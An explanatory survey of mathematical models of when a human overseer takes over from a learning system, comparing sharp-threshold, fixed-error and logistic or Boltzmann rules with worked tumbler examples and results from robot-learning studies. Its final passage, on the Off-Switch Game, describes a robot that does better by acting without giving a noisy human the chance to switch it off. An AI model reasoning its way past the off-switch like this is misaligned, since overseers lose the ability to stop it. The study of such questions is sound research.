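# Sharp-Threshold and Probabilistic Models of When a Human Overseer Takes Control

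## What does a model of an overseer's takeover decision describe?

Many learning systems act while a person watches them. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, or a web user watches a software agent book a flight. This person, the overseer, can take control or stop the system at any moment. Either act is called a takeover, or an "intervention" in much of the literature. Takeovers keep the system out of trouble, and the system can also learn from them what the overseer wants. To do so, it needs an intervention model, which is a rule or formula that gives the probability that the overseer will take over in each situation.

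Most intervention models are one of two types. In the first, the overseer steps in exactly when the system's action is worse than some limit. In the second, the chance of stepping in rises smoothly as the action gets worse.

### The setting and the log

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. A state s is the situation at one time step: where the robot's arm is, what it holds, how near the table edge is. An action a is what the system does at that step, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A reward is a number that scores a single step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value Q(s, a) as the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on:

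Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A robot carries a glass tumbler to someone at the far end of a table. Delivering the tumbler intact is worth 10 and smashing it is worth 0, with no discounting. If the robot moves along the table edge, it drops the tumbler 30% of the time, so that path is worth 7. If it moves across the middle, it drops the tumbler 2% of the time, so that path is worth 9.8. If the tumbler were plastic and a dropped one were still worth 8, the edge path would be worth 9.4 and the middle path 9.96, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

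At each step, a supervised system can log the state, its own action and whether the person took over. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also stores the next state and the person's action, which is undefined when the person did nothing. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected such a log for software agents in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent's help, which gave 400 runs with a yes-or-no intervention variable at every step.

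The log does not normally record the reason for the overseer's decision, including the value the overseer put on the action and the limit they had in mind. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, are a partial exception. They add a threshold to every entry, and after each takeover they asked their human expert how much error it had taken to trigger it.

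Suppose the robot carries the tumbler along the edge and the overseer does nothing. The edge path may be fine, it may be bad but not bad enough for the overseer to get up and intervene, or the overseer may have been looking at a phone. The log entry is the same in all three cases, so the learner needs an intervention model to estimate how probable inaction would be in each.

Most steps in the record contain no intervention. In the data that Guo and colleagues used to train and test their predictors, such steps outnumber the others by about seven to one, even after they excluded users who rarely intervened. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that a learner that ignores steps without an intervention loses information, because a person who chooses not to intervene has judged the robot's actions good enough.

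### The gate and the correction

A takeover involves deciding when to step in and what to do with the controls afterwards. Sharp-threshold and probabilistic models of takeover describe the first decision. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) represents that decision as a gating function g, the gate, and the second as a separate human policy, the correction. At each step, the person's action takes effect with probability g and the system's own action with probability 1 − g.

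An overseer's decision to take over is worth separating from the correction that follows, because the decision can be informative even when the correction is poor. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, observe that for many problems it is easier to detect a mistake than to correct it optimally. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. A good driver would not have got that close, so the braking is a poor example to learn from, but its timing is still evidence that something went wrong in the steps before. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, criticize most earlier work for using only the correction, either as a demonstration to copy or as a preference for the corrected motion over the original, and overlooking the person's decision to step in.

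The same division appears in work where an engineer designs the gate. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* defines an "interruption initiation function" and a separate interruption policy, with the aim that an agent learns neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. According to the paper, the function gives the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the red button, not the probability that a human presses it. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a case study in chess, reverses the roles. An AI overrides a human player, and the designers look for the best gate under a cap on how often it may do so.

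The learner does not explicitly know a human overseer's criteria for stepping in and can only infer them from the human's behaviour. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the main difficulty in using the whole record.

### The value gap and the threshold

The usual starting point is a comparison between two actions. Write a_r for the system's action and a_h for the action that the overseer would have taken in the same state. The value gap is

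Δ = Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_r)

For the glass tumbler on the edge path it is 9.8 − 7 = 2.8, and for the plastic one 9.96 − 9.4 = 0.56. (If Q assumes that the overseer's own policy continues from the next step, and that policy picks one definite action in each state, then Δ is what reinforcement learning calls the advantage function, with its sign reversed.)

The threshold c is the gap at which the overseer switches from tolerating to taking over or, in a smooth model, the gap at which the probability of a takeover is one half. With c = 1, an overseer who follows a sharp rule steps in for the glass but not for the plastic. Korkmaz and Bıyık motivate their model with a similar example of a glass jar and a plastic jar at the edge of a countertop. They also say that c is high when stepping in is difficult, so that only a very large gap will provoke a takeover, while an overseer who can step in without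 effort may do so continually. The threshold therefore depends partly on the interface, and the same person may have a different c when holding a joystick than when standing across the room.

The Q in this definition describes the overseer's judgement of value, which need not match the true value. Luo and colleagues give their simulated overseer one value function for judging the robot and a separate, possibly much worse, policy for correcting it. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, the overseer has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the comparison is with the average value of the actions the overseer expects. An overseer who wrongly believes that a careful robot is about to lunge will see a large gap in value even though there is none.

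Other models instead compare the action's value with a fixed level. Spencer and colleagues assign a cost to each state-action pair and treat the pair as good enough if its cost does not exceed a constant. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) applies a similar idea to a person supervising a team of robots. In its model, the supervisor always steps in at the same level of a mental value function, and that level is the boundary of the situations they regard as safe.

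The fixed-level and gap versions are equivalent if the overseer's own action has the same value K in every state, because "the robot's action is worth less than L" then means the same as "the gap exceeds K − L". Otherwise their predictions can differ. Suppose the glass is already slipping out of the gripper, so the robot's next action is worth 1 and the person's best action is worth 1.5. A model with a fixed level of 8 predicts a takeover, but a gap model with c = 1 does not, since the person would gain only 0.5. Now suppose the robot handles the glass safely but clumsily, for a value of 8.5 where the person would get 9.8. The fixed-level model predicts no takeover, but the gap model predicts one because the person would gain 1.3.

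### Missed, spurious and late takeovers

Real overseers do not apply their thresholds perfectly. A takeover is missed if the gap has passed the overseer's threshold but the overseer does not take control. It is spurious if the overseer takes control when the gap has not passed the threshold, and late if the overseer takes control some steps after the gap first passed it. In a step-by-step log, a late takeover looks like a series of missed ones until the overseer acts.

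Each of these is an error only by the overseer's own standard, and standards vary widely. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by how often they intervened, for how long, at what point in the task, and whether they then handed control back. The "hands-off" group rarely intervened and let the agent run most tasks from start to finish. The "hands-on" group intervened often and did many of the steps themselves. A hands-on user would see many missed takeovers in a hands-off user's log, but there may be none by the hands-off user's own standard if that user has a high threshold for taking over.

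The same applies to takeovers that look premature. Some users in Guo and colleagues' study would stop the agent before it made a mistake, especially if they could not undo the mistake or had already had to repeat the task because of earlier errors. For a user with a low threshold and a bad memory of the last attempt, stopping early is consistent with that threshold, even if an outsider might call the takeover spurious.

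Still, some takeovers are late by any standard. Zhu and colleagues report that during their data collection the expert failed to react in time on multiple occasions, and sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash. At other times the expert could see the agent slowly going wrong and may have waited to find out whether it would recover. These cases are harder to classify, because a person who waits on purpose is arguably on time by a looser standard. Zhu and colleagues represent every delay, including those caused by distraction, as a higher threshold.

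Overseers also take over needlessly, sometimes in unexpected situations. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. Those people may not have considered their corrections unnecessary.

### Likelihood and the families of model

A learner uses likelihood to draw conclusions from a log. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true. When the logged behaviour is more probable under one hypothesis than another, the learner shifts belief toward the first.

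Suppose the robot knows that c = 1 but cannot tell whether its tumbler is glass or plastic, so the gap on the edge path is either 2.8 or 0.56. The table shows the probability of a takeover in each case under three kinds of model.

| Model | Probability of a takeover | Glass (Δ = 2.8) | Plastic (Δ = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp-threshold rule | 1 if Δ > c, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold rule with fixed error rates | One constant if Δ > c, another if not (here 0.95 and 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
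| Smooth link function | Rises along an S-shaped curve, one half at Δ = c (here 1/(1 + exp(−(Δ − c)))) | 0.86 | 0.39 |

The robot takes the edge path and the overseer does nothing. Under the sharp rule, this proves that the tumbler is plastic. With the fixed error rates, which match a setting that Luo and colleagues give for their simulated overseers, inaction is 19 times as likely if the tumbler is plastic as if it is glass (0.95 against 0.05). With the smooth curve, it is only about 4 times as likely (0.61 against 0.14). A takeover would have proved that the tumbler was glass under the sharp rule, but would have favored glass by 19 to 1 with fixed error rates and by only 2.2 to 1 with the smooth curve. The smooth curve is also the only one of the three models that makes a takeover more likely for a terrible action than for a bad one. At a gap of 10, it makes a takeover all but certain,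 while the probability with fixed error rates stays at 0.95.

The likelihoods multiply over several steps, so three silent steps on the edge path turn the ratio of 4 into roughly 80 and the ratio of 19 into almost 7,000. This assumes that the overseer's decisions at each step are independent, given the gap. That is a strong assumption, since an overseer who has looked away at one step has probably not looked back by the next.

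Modelers also choose the shape of the curve separately from the quantity that goes into it. Zhu and colleagues apply a sharp rule to the error accumulated over a window of recent steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues use a threshold with two constant takeover probabilities, much as Luo and colleagues do, but apply it to how much the robot's situation has improved over the last several steps, so their overseer reacts when the robot has stopped making progress.

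## How does a sharp-threshold rule read a takeover and its absence?

A learner that assumes a sharp-threshold rule can turn every step in the log into an inequality:

- If the overseer did nothing, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_r) ≤ c.
- If the overseer took over, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_r) > c.

The learner permanently rules out any hypothesis about the overseer's values that violates even one inequality, and it has no basis in the log for preferring one remaining hypothesis to another.

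### How the set of possible values shrinks

Suppose the robot with the tumbler knows that c = 1 but does not know L, the value lost if the tumbler drops. (In the earlier example, L was 10 for glass and 2 for plastic.) The overseer would cross the middle of the table, where the chance of a drop is 2%, so a path with a drop chance of p has a gap of (p − 0.02)L. If the robot takes the edge path, at 30%, and the overseer takes over, then 0.28L > 1, so L is more than 3.57. If the robot next tries a path at 12% and the overseer does nothing, then 0.10L ≤ 1, so L is at most 10. On a third path, at 22%, a takeover would show that L is between 5 and 10, and no takeover would show that it is between 3.57 and 5.

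A second takeover on the edge path would not narrow the range of L, because every remaining value already predicts it. Only steps for which the remaining values predict different responses can narrow the range. If the robot's actions get worse gradually and the overseer reacts promptly, the threshold must lie between the gap at the last silent step and the gap at the takeover, so those two steps provide most of the information. A contradictory pair, such as silence and a takeover on the same path, rules out every value of L.

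If the robot does not know c either, the takeover at 30% and the silence at 12% show only that L/c lies between 3.57 and 10. A tolerant overseer with a valuable tumbler and a fussy overseer with a cheap one would produce identical logs. The log also does not distinguish a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 0.9 when c = 1, since the overseer stays silent at both. The robot can learn the overseer's threshold, but very little about how value varies on either side of it.

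### Overseers that follow the rule exactly

When the overseer is a program, a sharp-threshold rule can describe its behavior exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a safety layer that overrides a learner's action if its estimated risk exceeds that of a backup policy by more than a set amount. Because the rule compares the two risks, the layer does not intervene where the backup policy would be no safer, so the learner can explore there. A rule based only on the risk of the learner's own action can be too conservative in these situations, such as when the glass is already slipping out of the gripper.

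*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares two sharp rules for when one program, the teacher, takes over from another, the student. With an action-difference rule, the teacher takes over whenever the student acts too differently from the teacher. With a value-gap rule, it takes over only if its own action would be better by more than a threshold. Suppose the teacher would stay behind a slow car and the student wants to overtake. The action-difference rule blocks the student, while the value-gap rule lets it go ahead if overtaking has a good enough expected return. So if the teacher doesn't take over, the action-difference rule implies that the student did roughly what the teacher would have done, while the value-gap rule implies only that the teacher could not have done much better.

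That tolerance can add up. Xue and colleagues prove that with the value-gap rule, teacher and student together fall short of the teacher alone by at most the threshold divided by 1 − γ. With a threshold of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10.

In the working version, the teacher also takes over when its several value estimates disagree too much, which happens in unfamiliar situations. A takeover therefore doesn't always mean that the gap was large. Human overseers presumably take over out of uncertainty too, and a learner built on a pure value-gap rule would wrongly treat their caution as disapproval.

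### Expert intervention learning

With a human overseer, the learner has to estimate the values and the threshold together. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for this called expert intervention learning, which Spencer and colleagues extended in 2021. The method assumes that the overseer is an expert at the task who regards some region of state-action pairs as good enough. While the robot stays in that region, the expert leaves it alone, even if it does things the expert would not have done. As soon as the robot leaves the region, the expert takes over and steers it back.

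This rule has a sharp threshold at a fixed level. The learner represents it with a score Q_θ(s, a), with adjustable weights θ. The score is a cost, so the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. The score only has to put each state-action pair on the correct side of a bound B and rank the expert's actions ahead of the alternatives. It doesn't have to equal an expected total, because this setting has no rewards.

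Each run of the robot produces up to three kinds of labelled step:

1. **Good-enough steps** are the robot's own steps until shortly before the takeover, or all of them if the expert never takes over. Each gives the constraint Q_θ(s, a) ≤ B.
2. **Bad steps** are the robot's last steps before the takeover. Each gives the constraint Q_θ(s, a) > B. The engineer chooses how many steps to include, which was 15 in the driving experiments.
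3. **Intervention steps** are those on which the expert was in control. Each gives the constraint Q_θ(s, a) < Q_θ(s, a′) for every other action a′, so the expert's action must score better than the alternatives.

A step can have more than one label. The engineer may also mark the expert's first few steps as bad, because the situation was already bad when the expert took over, but still have the robot copy the expert's actions in those steps.

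The value of B makes no difference. Suppose B = 5 and some score function satisfies all the constraints. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, and every pair stays on the same side of the new bound, 0. In the driving experiments, the score includes a constant term that can absorb this shift, so Spencer and colleagues set B to 0. The expert's strictness, however, had a large effect on the results.

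### From hard constraints to hinge losses

Ideally, the learner would choose the θ that breaks the fewest constraints. But a count of broken constraints jumps from one whole number to the next, which makes it hard to minimize. Spencer and colleagues replace it with hinge losses, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation when it does not:

- good-enough step: max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − B)
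- bad step: max(0, B − Q_θ(s, a))
- intervention step: the sum over all a′ of max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a′))

The total loss is the sum of the first two plus the third times a weight λ, which they set to 1.

With hinge losses, the fitted method is less strict than the rule it assumes, because it can estimate L even when the observations conflict. Suppose the tumbler's overseer takes over three times on the 12% path but once lets the robot travel along the 30% path. No value of L fits all four observations, so the strict rule gives no estimate. Hinge losses on the same inequalities add up to max(0, 0.28L − 1) + 3 × max(0, 1 − 0.10L), which is smallest at L = 10. This estimate fits the three takeovers and treats the absence of a takeover on the 30% path as an error. If there had been only one takeover, the minimum would have been at L = 3.57, which fits the absence instead.

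A learner that weighs errors this way already behaves as though the overseer were noisy. For large violations, a linear penalty has the same shape as a logistic model's negative log-likelihood.

The relaxation also allows a trivial solution that the strict inequalities would have excluded. If the learner gives every state-action pair a score of exactly B, it incurs no loss under any of the three formulas, but the scores don't distinguish between pairs. A working implementation therefore needs an addition, such as a margin around B, to keep the learner from this solution.

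### The regret guarantee

The robot's policy determines which states it visits, so every update to θ changes the data it collects next. Spencer and colleagues handle this by training in rounds. In each round, the robot acts with its current weights, adds the newly labelled steps to all the earlier ones, and refits θ to the whole set.

Let ε_N be the average loss over N rounds of the single θ that is best in hindsight. The regret R_N is the robot's actual average loss minus ε_N. By the theorem, at least one of the N policies has an expected loss of at most ε_N + R_N on the states it visits itself. This holds because the best of N policies cannot be worse than their average, which is ε_N + R_N by the definition of regret. For strongly convex losses, R_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

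The guarantee therefore weakens as ε_N grows. If the expert takes over at one consistent threshold and the score function can represent it, ε_N can be close to zero. If the expert's takeovers contradict one another, no θ fits them well, and further rounds do not help.

The same guarantee holds if the learner uses only the good-enough and bad labels, so an overseer with only a stop button can still teach the robot to stay in the good-enough region. Learning only from the person's corrections can fail. HG-DAgger, an earlier method, learns this way, although it lets the person decide when to take over. Spencer and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a robot can turn left or right at a first junction. If it turns left, it reaches a state where the expert always takes over and turns left again. A robot that has learned to turn left both times imitates the expert perfectly, yet triggers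 a takeover on every run. It could learn to turn right at the first junction from the timing of the takeovers, but not from the corrections.

### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth scale car that chose among 64 short maneuvers. They scored each maneuver on features such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. They trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, in runs of 50 to 70 steps.

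In simulation, the expert was a program with hand-tuned weights and an adjustable threshold. Expert intervention learning beat HG-DAgger, DAgger (in which the expert labels every state the robot visits) and behavioral cloning (in which the robot copies recorded expert driving) on both stretches. It did so whether one counts all steps or only those on which the expert had to supply an action.

They also varied the expert's threshold from very strict to very lax and got the best results in the middle of the range. A strict expert took over so often that the car saw few varied states, and supplied more actions than necessary. A lax expert hardly ever took over, so the car received neither corrections nor demonstrations.

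A human expert then supervised the physical car on the right turn. The table gives the number of steps before each method reliably avoided collisions and its driving style after 24 rounds.

| Method | Expert's steps | All steps | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
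| Behavioral cloning | never succeeded (over 1,680) | never succeeded (over 1,680) | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

On the real car, expert intervention learning was the slower of the two successful methods. At 70 steps per round, it needed 16 rounds, while HG-DAgger needed 8. But it drove better. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from emergency recoveries, and its car weaved from side to side. Expert intervention learning also learned from the long, smooth stretches when the expert did not intervene, and its steering came close to the human driver's.

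The human expert had instructions to take over as consistently as possible, based on collision risk and jerkiness. The experiment therefore measures how well the method learns from someone trying to follow the rule. It provides little evidence about whether overseers follow such a rule when nobody asks them to.

### An inconsistent expert

In 2020, Spencer and colleagues said they planned a user study to test what happens when experts are less consistent or less skilled. The 2021 paper examines the question with a simulated expert instead. The task is CarRacing, a video game in which the learner sees only the screen's pixels. A neural network trained to play the game supplies the expert's actions, and its value estimates determine when the expert takes over.

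The network often gave very different estimates for similar-looking states, so the learner received some bad states labelled as good and some good states labelled as bad. Expert intervention learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent or unskilled expert limits how well the learner can perform, and suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect.

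The test does not show how much of this is due to the threshold rule. HG-DAgger, which does not use silent steps, also reached a ceiling. The simulated expert was both suboptimal and inconsistent, and either flaw could have limited the learner.

### A threshold with fixed error rates

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, builds the overseer's mistakes into the rule. A simulated overseer takes over with probability h if the gap exceeds a threshold δ, and with probability 1 − h otherwise. Luo and colleagues write β for h, but "hit rate" is a clearer name because β usually stands for the steepness of a smooth curve. This one number sets both error rates. At 0.95, the overseer misses 5% of the bad steps and takes over at 5% of the good ones. The two constants in the model of Teegavarapu and colleagues are independent, so their overseer can often miss bad steps without also often taking over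 at good ones.

If the chance of a takeover is even 5% at every step, a flawless run of 100 steps would pass without one only about 0.6% of the time.

Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold effective in practice. The overseer is likely to take over if 0.97 times the value of the overseer's own action is greater than the value of the robot's action. When values are positive, this means the gap between the two must exceed 3% of the value of the overseer's action. For the glass tumbler, where the middle path is worth 9.8, the threshold would be about 0.29. For the glass already slipping from the gripper, where the best action is worth 1.5, it would be 0.045. The formula fails when values are negative. If the best action is worth −10 and the robot chooses it, the overseer would still be likely to take over, because 0.97 × −10 is −9.7, which is greater than −10.

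### What RLIF learns from a takeover

RLIF applies ordinary reinforcement learning rather than using this model to infer the overseer's values. It gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. The resulting value function estimates the negative of the number of future takeovers, with later ones discounted.

The error rates matter less here than they would for a strict reading of each step. With a hit rate of 0.95, an acceptable action receives an average reward of −0.05 and an unacceptable one −0.95. As long as the hit rate is above 0.5, acceptable actions have the higher average reward, so the best policy stays on the acceptable side of the same boundary. Errors make the reward noisier, so the robot may need more data. The argument assumes that the robot can stay on the acceptable side in every state, and a policy that avoids takeovers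 may still fail at the task.

Luo and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. As in the result of Xue and colleagues, one term is proportional to the threshold divided by 1 − γ. The other is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the overseer's own policy and that of the policy behind the overseer's judgement. So a robot can surpass an overseer who judges well but acts poorly. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes only the shortfall of the overseer's own policy.

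In a 6-by-6 grid maze, RLIF learned from takeovers alone a policy that followed the correct route from start to goal, but its value function still differed from the true one.

### Informative and random takeovers

If the timing of takeovers carries information, RLIF should do worse when they come at random. Luo and colleagues compared random and non-random takeovers on three simulated tasks, which were rotating a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs, and hopping. The expert levels in the table show how well the overseer's own policy performs relative to a reference expert. Pen results are success rates in percent, and the others are scores on a scale where 100 matches the reference expert.

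| Task and expert level | Takeovers based on the value gap | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen, 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walker, 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walker, 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 |

On the walker, the timing of takeovers matters a great deal with a weak expert but hardly at all with the best one, presumably because the robot can learn from the best expert's good actions even when they come at random moments. Results with random takeovers also varied widely between runs.

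A further test separates the overseer's judgement from its skill. On the walker, an overseer with good judgement but 20% skill led to a score of 102.9. When Luo and colleagues replaced the value function behind that judgement with one learned from a 10% expert, the score fell to 33.6. An overseer with the same poor judgement but 110% skill led to an average score of 78.9, but the runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 50) that this average means little. The overseer's judgement about when to take over seems to matter at least as much as its skill.

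Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully represent real people, so they also had a human operator supervise a robot arm and take over by touching a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95% success. These results are good evidence that a robot can learn from the timing of a real person's takeovers, but much weaker evidence for a threshold with 5% errors on each side, because nobody estimated the operator's threshold or error rates.

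*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) returns to a pure sharp rule for its default simulated overseer. A smaller threshold makes the takeovers more informative, because the overseer lets fewer mediocre actions pass. This is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' finding that an overseer can be too strict, because their strictest expert was in control so much of the time that the car had little chance to make mistakes. The 2026 paper also introduces RIFT, which adds a regularization term to RLIF. RIFT did better throughout, and its lead was largest when takeovers carried little information and the robot started from a good prior policy.

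### A boundary that shifts: supervisor safe sets

The threshold can also introduce errors. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, the supervisor judges each situation by a reachability value function, which is roughly the smallest clearance the robot would have from any obstacle if it steered as well as possible from then on. An idealized supervisor steps in when this value falls to a margin μ, and the safe set consists of the situations with values above μ.

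The supervisor may be wrong about how the robots move. A person who thinks they turn more slowly than they do will expect them to need more room, and will take over earlier than necessary. The learner therefore has to estimate both the margin and the person's beliefs about the robots.

A noisy version of the model adds a normally distributed random amount to μ at every judgement. Unlike a fixed error rate, this noise matters mainly near the boundary. The overseer almost never takes over when the robot is far inside the safe set, and almost always does when it is far outside.

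The fitting procedure uses only the points where the person took over and ignores the steps without a takeover. It treats each takeover as a noisy reading of the boundary, whereas the sharp rule gets only an inequality from it. For each candidate belief about how fast the robots can turn, the procedure computes the value at every takeover point. The mean of those values estimates μ, and their variance estimates the noise. The learner then picks the belief that makes the observed takeovers most likely.

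In a study of the model, twelve people practised steering a simulated robot, then watched robots drive toward obstacles and chose when to step in. Of the 440 takeovers, 397 (90%) came while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle. Most of these were probably premature only by an outsider's standard, not by the participant's own.

In the final phase, participants supervised teams of robots that failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Participants had to remove any obstacle that a robot had missed, without being told which ones. Removing an obstacle that the robots had detected counted as a false positive. The robots turned away from obstacles at one of three boundaries: a standard one based on their true abilities, one learned from the participant's earlier takeovers, or a conservative one that doubled the size of each obstacle.

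| Boundary | False positives per trial | Share of the standard figure, predicted | Share of the standard figure, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 29% | 37.3% |

The predictions came from the earlier phase, so the model passed a real test, at least for the group as a whole. The learned boundary left many false positives because it sits at the average takeover point, and about half of a noisy supervisor's takeovers happen before that point. If the robots turned away two standard deviations earlier, they would avoid more than 97% of the situations where participants had stepped in.

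The learned boundary produced significantly fewer false positives than the standard one, but it did not measurably increase participants' trust in the robots. Participants also did not prefer it to the conservative boundary, which involved no learning about them.

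## How do probit, logistic and Boltzmann models turn value into a chance of takeover?

An overseer can apply one threshold faithfully and still look inconsistent. On one trip along the table edge the tumbler seems to be in danger, and on an identical trip an hour later it seems fine. Probit, logistic and Boltzmann models can all describe such a person. The overseer compares two options, taking over and letting the system run, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Each perceived value includes a random error:

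- taking over looks worth Q(s, a_h) − c + ε₁
- letting the system run looks worth Q(s, a_r) + ε₂

The overseer compares the value of taking over, minus a penalty c and plus a random error ε₁, with the value of not taking over plus a random error ε₂. The penalty c is the threshold. The overseer takes over if the first amount is larger, which is the same as ε₂ − ε₁ < Δ − c, where Δ is the value of taking over minus the value of not taking over. The probability of a takeover is therefore F(Δ − c), where F(x) is the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than x. F is the link function, and its shape depends only on the distribution of the errors.

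### Normal errors: the probit model

The idea comes from psychology. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered people who compare the same two things repeatedly, such as two samples of handwriting, and do not always give the same answer. Thurstone proposed that the impression each sample makes varies from one occasion to the next along a normal curve, and that the person prefers the sample that makes the better impression at the time. If the two impressions have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the variance of their difference is

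σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂

and the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ((Δ − c)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the probit model. The biologist Chester Bliss coined the name in 1934, from "probability unit", in work on how the share of organisms killed rises with the dose of a poison.

Correlation between the two errors changes the chance of a takeover. In Thurstone's example, both samples look better than usual to a judge in a generous mood, so the two errors largely cancel. For the glass tumbler on the edge path (Δ = 2.8), with c = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for each impression, the chance of a takeover is 0.90 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.75. The errors can cancel only when the overseer compares two perceived values. An overseer who compares the robot's action with a fixed level perceives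 only one value, so the full effect of a generous mood remains as noise.

Thurstone defined his scale by spacing the samples so that the impressions were normally distributed, rather than assuming they were normal on an existing scale. He then proposed checking whether the spacing calculated from one sample also held for the others. A modeler who computes Q from a reward function has already fixed the units, so in a takeover model normality is an assumption that could be false.

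### Gumbel errors: the logistic model

Now suppose that the two errors are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, also called an extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Its density is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. To find the distribution of the difference, hold ε₁ fixed and write t = exp(−βε₁). The probability that ε₂ is less than ε₁ + x is then exp(−t·exp(−βx)). Because t has the density exp(−t), averaging over all its values gives

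∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−βx))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−βx))

With x = Δ − c, this is the logistic model. Lecture notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, give the variance of each error as π²/(6β²), so a large β means little noise. The model is appealing partly because it is convenient, since Φ has no such simple formula.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. Decision Science News explains that the axiom implies a ratio rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method, and credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce in Access Magazine. In 1974 he completed the link between the two derivations by showing that the logit formula implies extreme-value errors.

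### The Boltzmann choice between stopping and continuing

If an option's strength is exp(β × its value), the ratio rule becomes the Boltzmann model. With two options,

P(takeover) = exp(β(Q(s, a_h) − c)) / [exp(β(Q(s, a_h) − c)) + exp(βQ(s, a_r))]

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives 1/(1 + exp(−β(Δ − c))), which is the logistic model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other names for the same mathematics, "multinomial logit" for any number of options and "Bradley-Terry" for pairs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the Boltzmann assumption the standard model of human decisions, and says that most methods treat β as a fixed number.

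Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the Boltzmann model to switching a robot off. The person chooses between "off", which stands for a run in which the robot stays where it is until the end, and doing nothing, which stands for the run the robot was about to carry out. Suppose β = 1 and an intact but undelivered tumbler is worth 8. The edge path is worth 7, so stopping is better by 1 and the person chooses "off" with probability 0.73. The middle path is worth 9.8, so stopping is worse by 1.8 and the probability falls to 0.14. This formula has no separate c, but the lost delivery has a similar effect because it lowers the value of stopping.

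Jeon and colleagues also justify the Boltzmann model without assuming random errors. Suppose a modeler knows only that the overseer's choices earn, on average, a reward within ε of the best available. Of all the choice probabilities consistent with this, the Boltzmann ones have the highest entropy, so using them adds the fewest assumptions. A larger ε gives a smaller β.

For a machine that can evade its overseer, the difference between a sharp and a smooth curve can decide whether it does so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can either act at once or propose an action and give a human the chance to switch it off. Say the robot believes that the action is worth +2 to the human with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 1.6 on average. If the human blocks exactly the harmful actions, asking first is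 worth 1.8. If the human follows a logistic curve with β = 1, asking is worth only 1.56, mostly because the human blocks the good action 12% of the time, so the robot does better by not asking. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a larger β means a noisier human.)

### From a sharp rule to a coin flip

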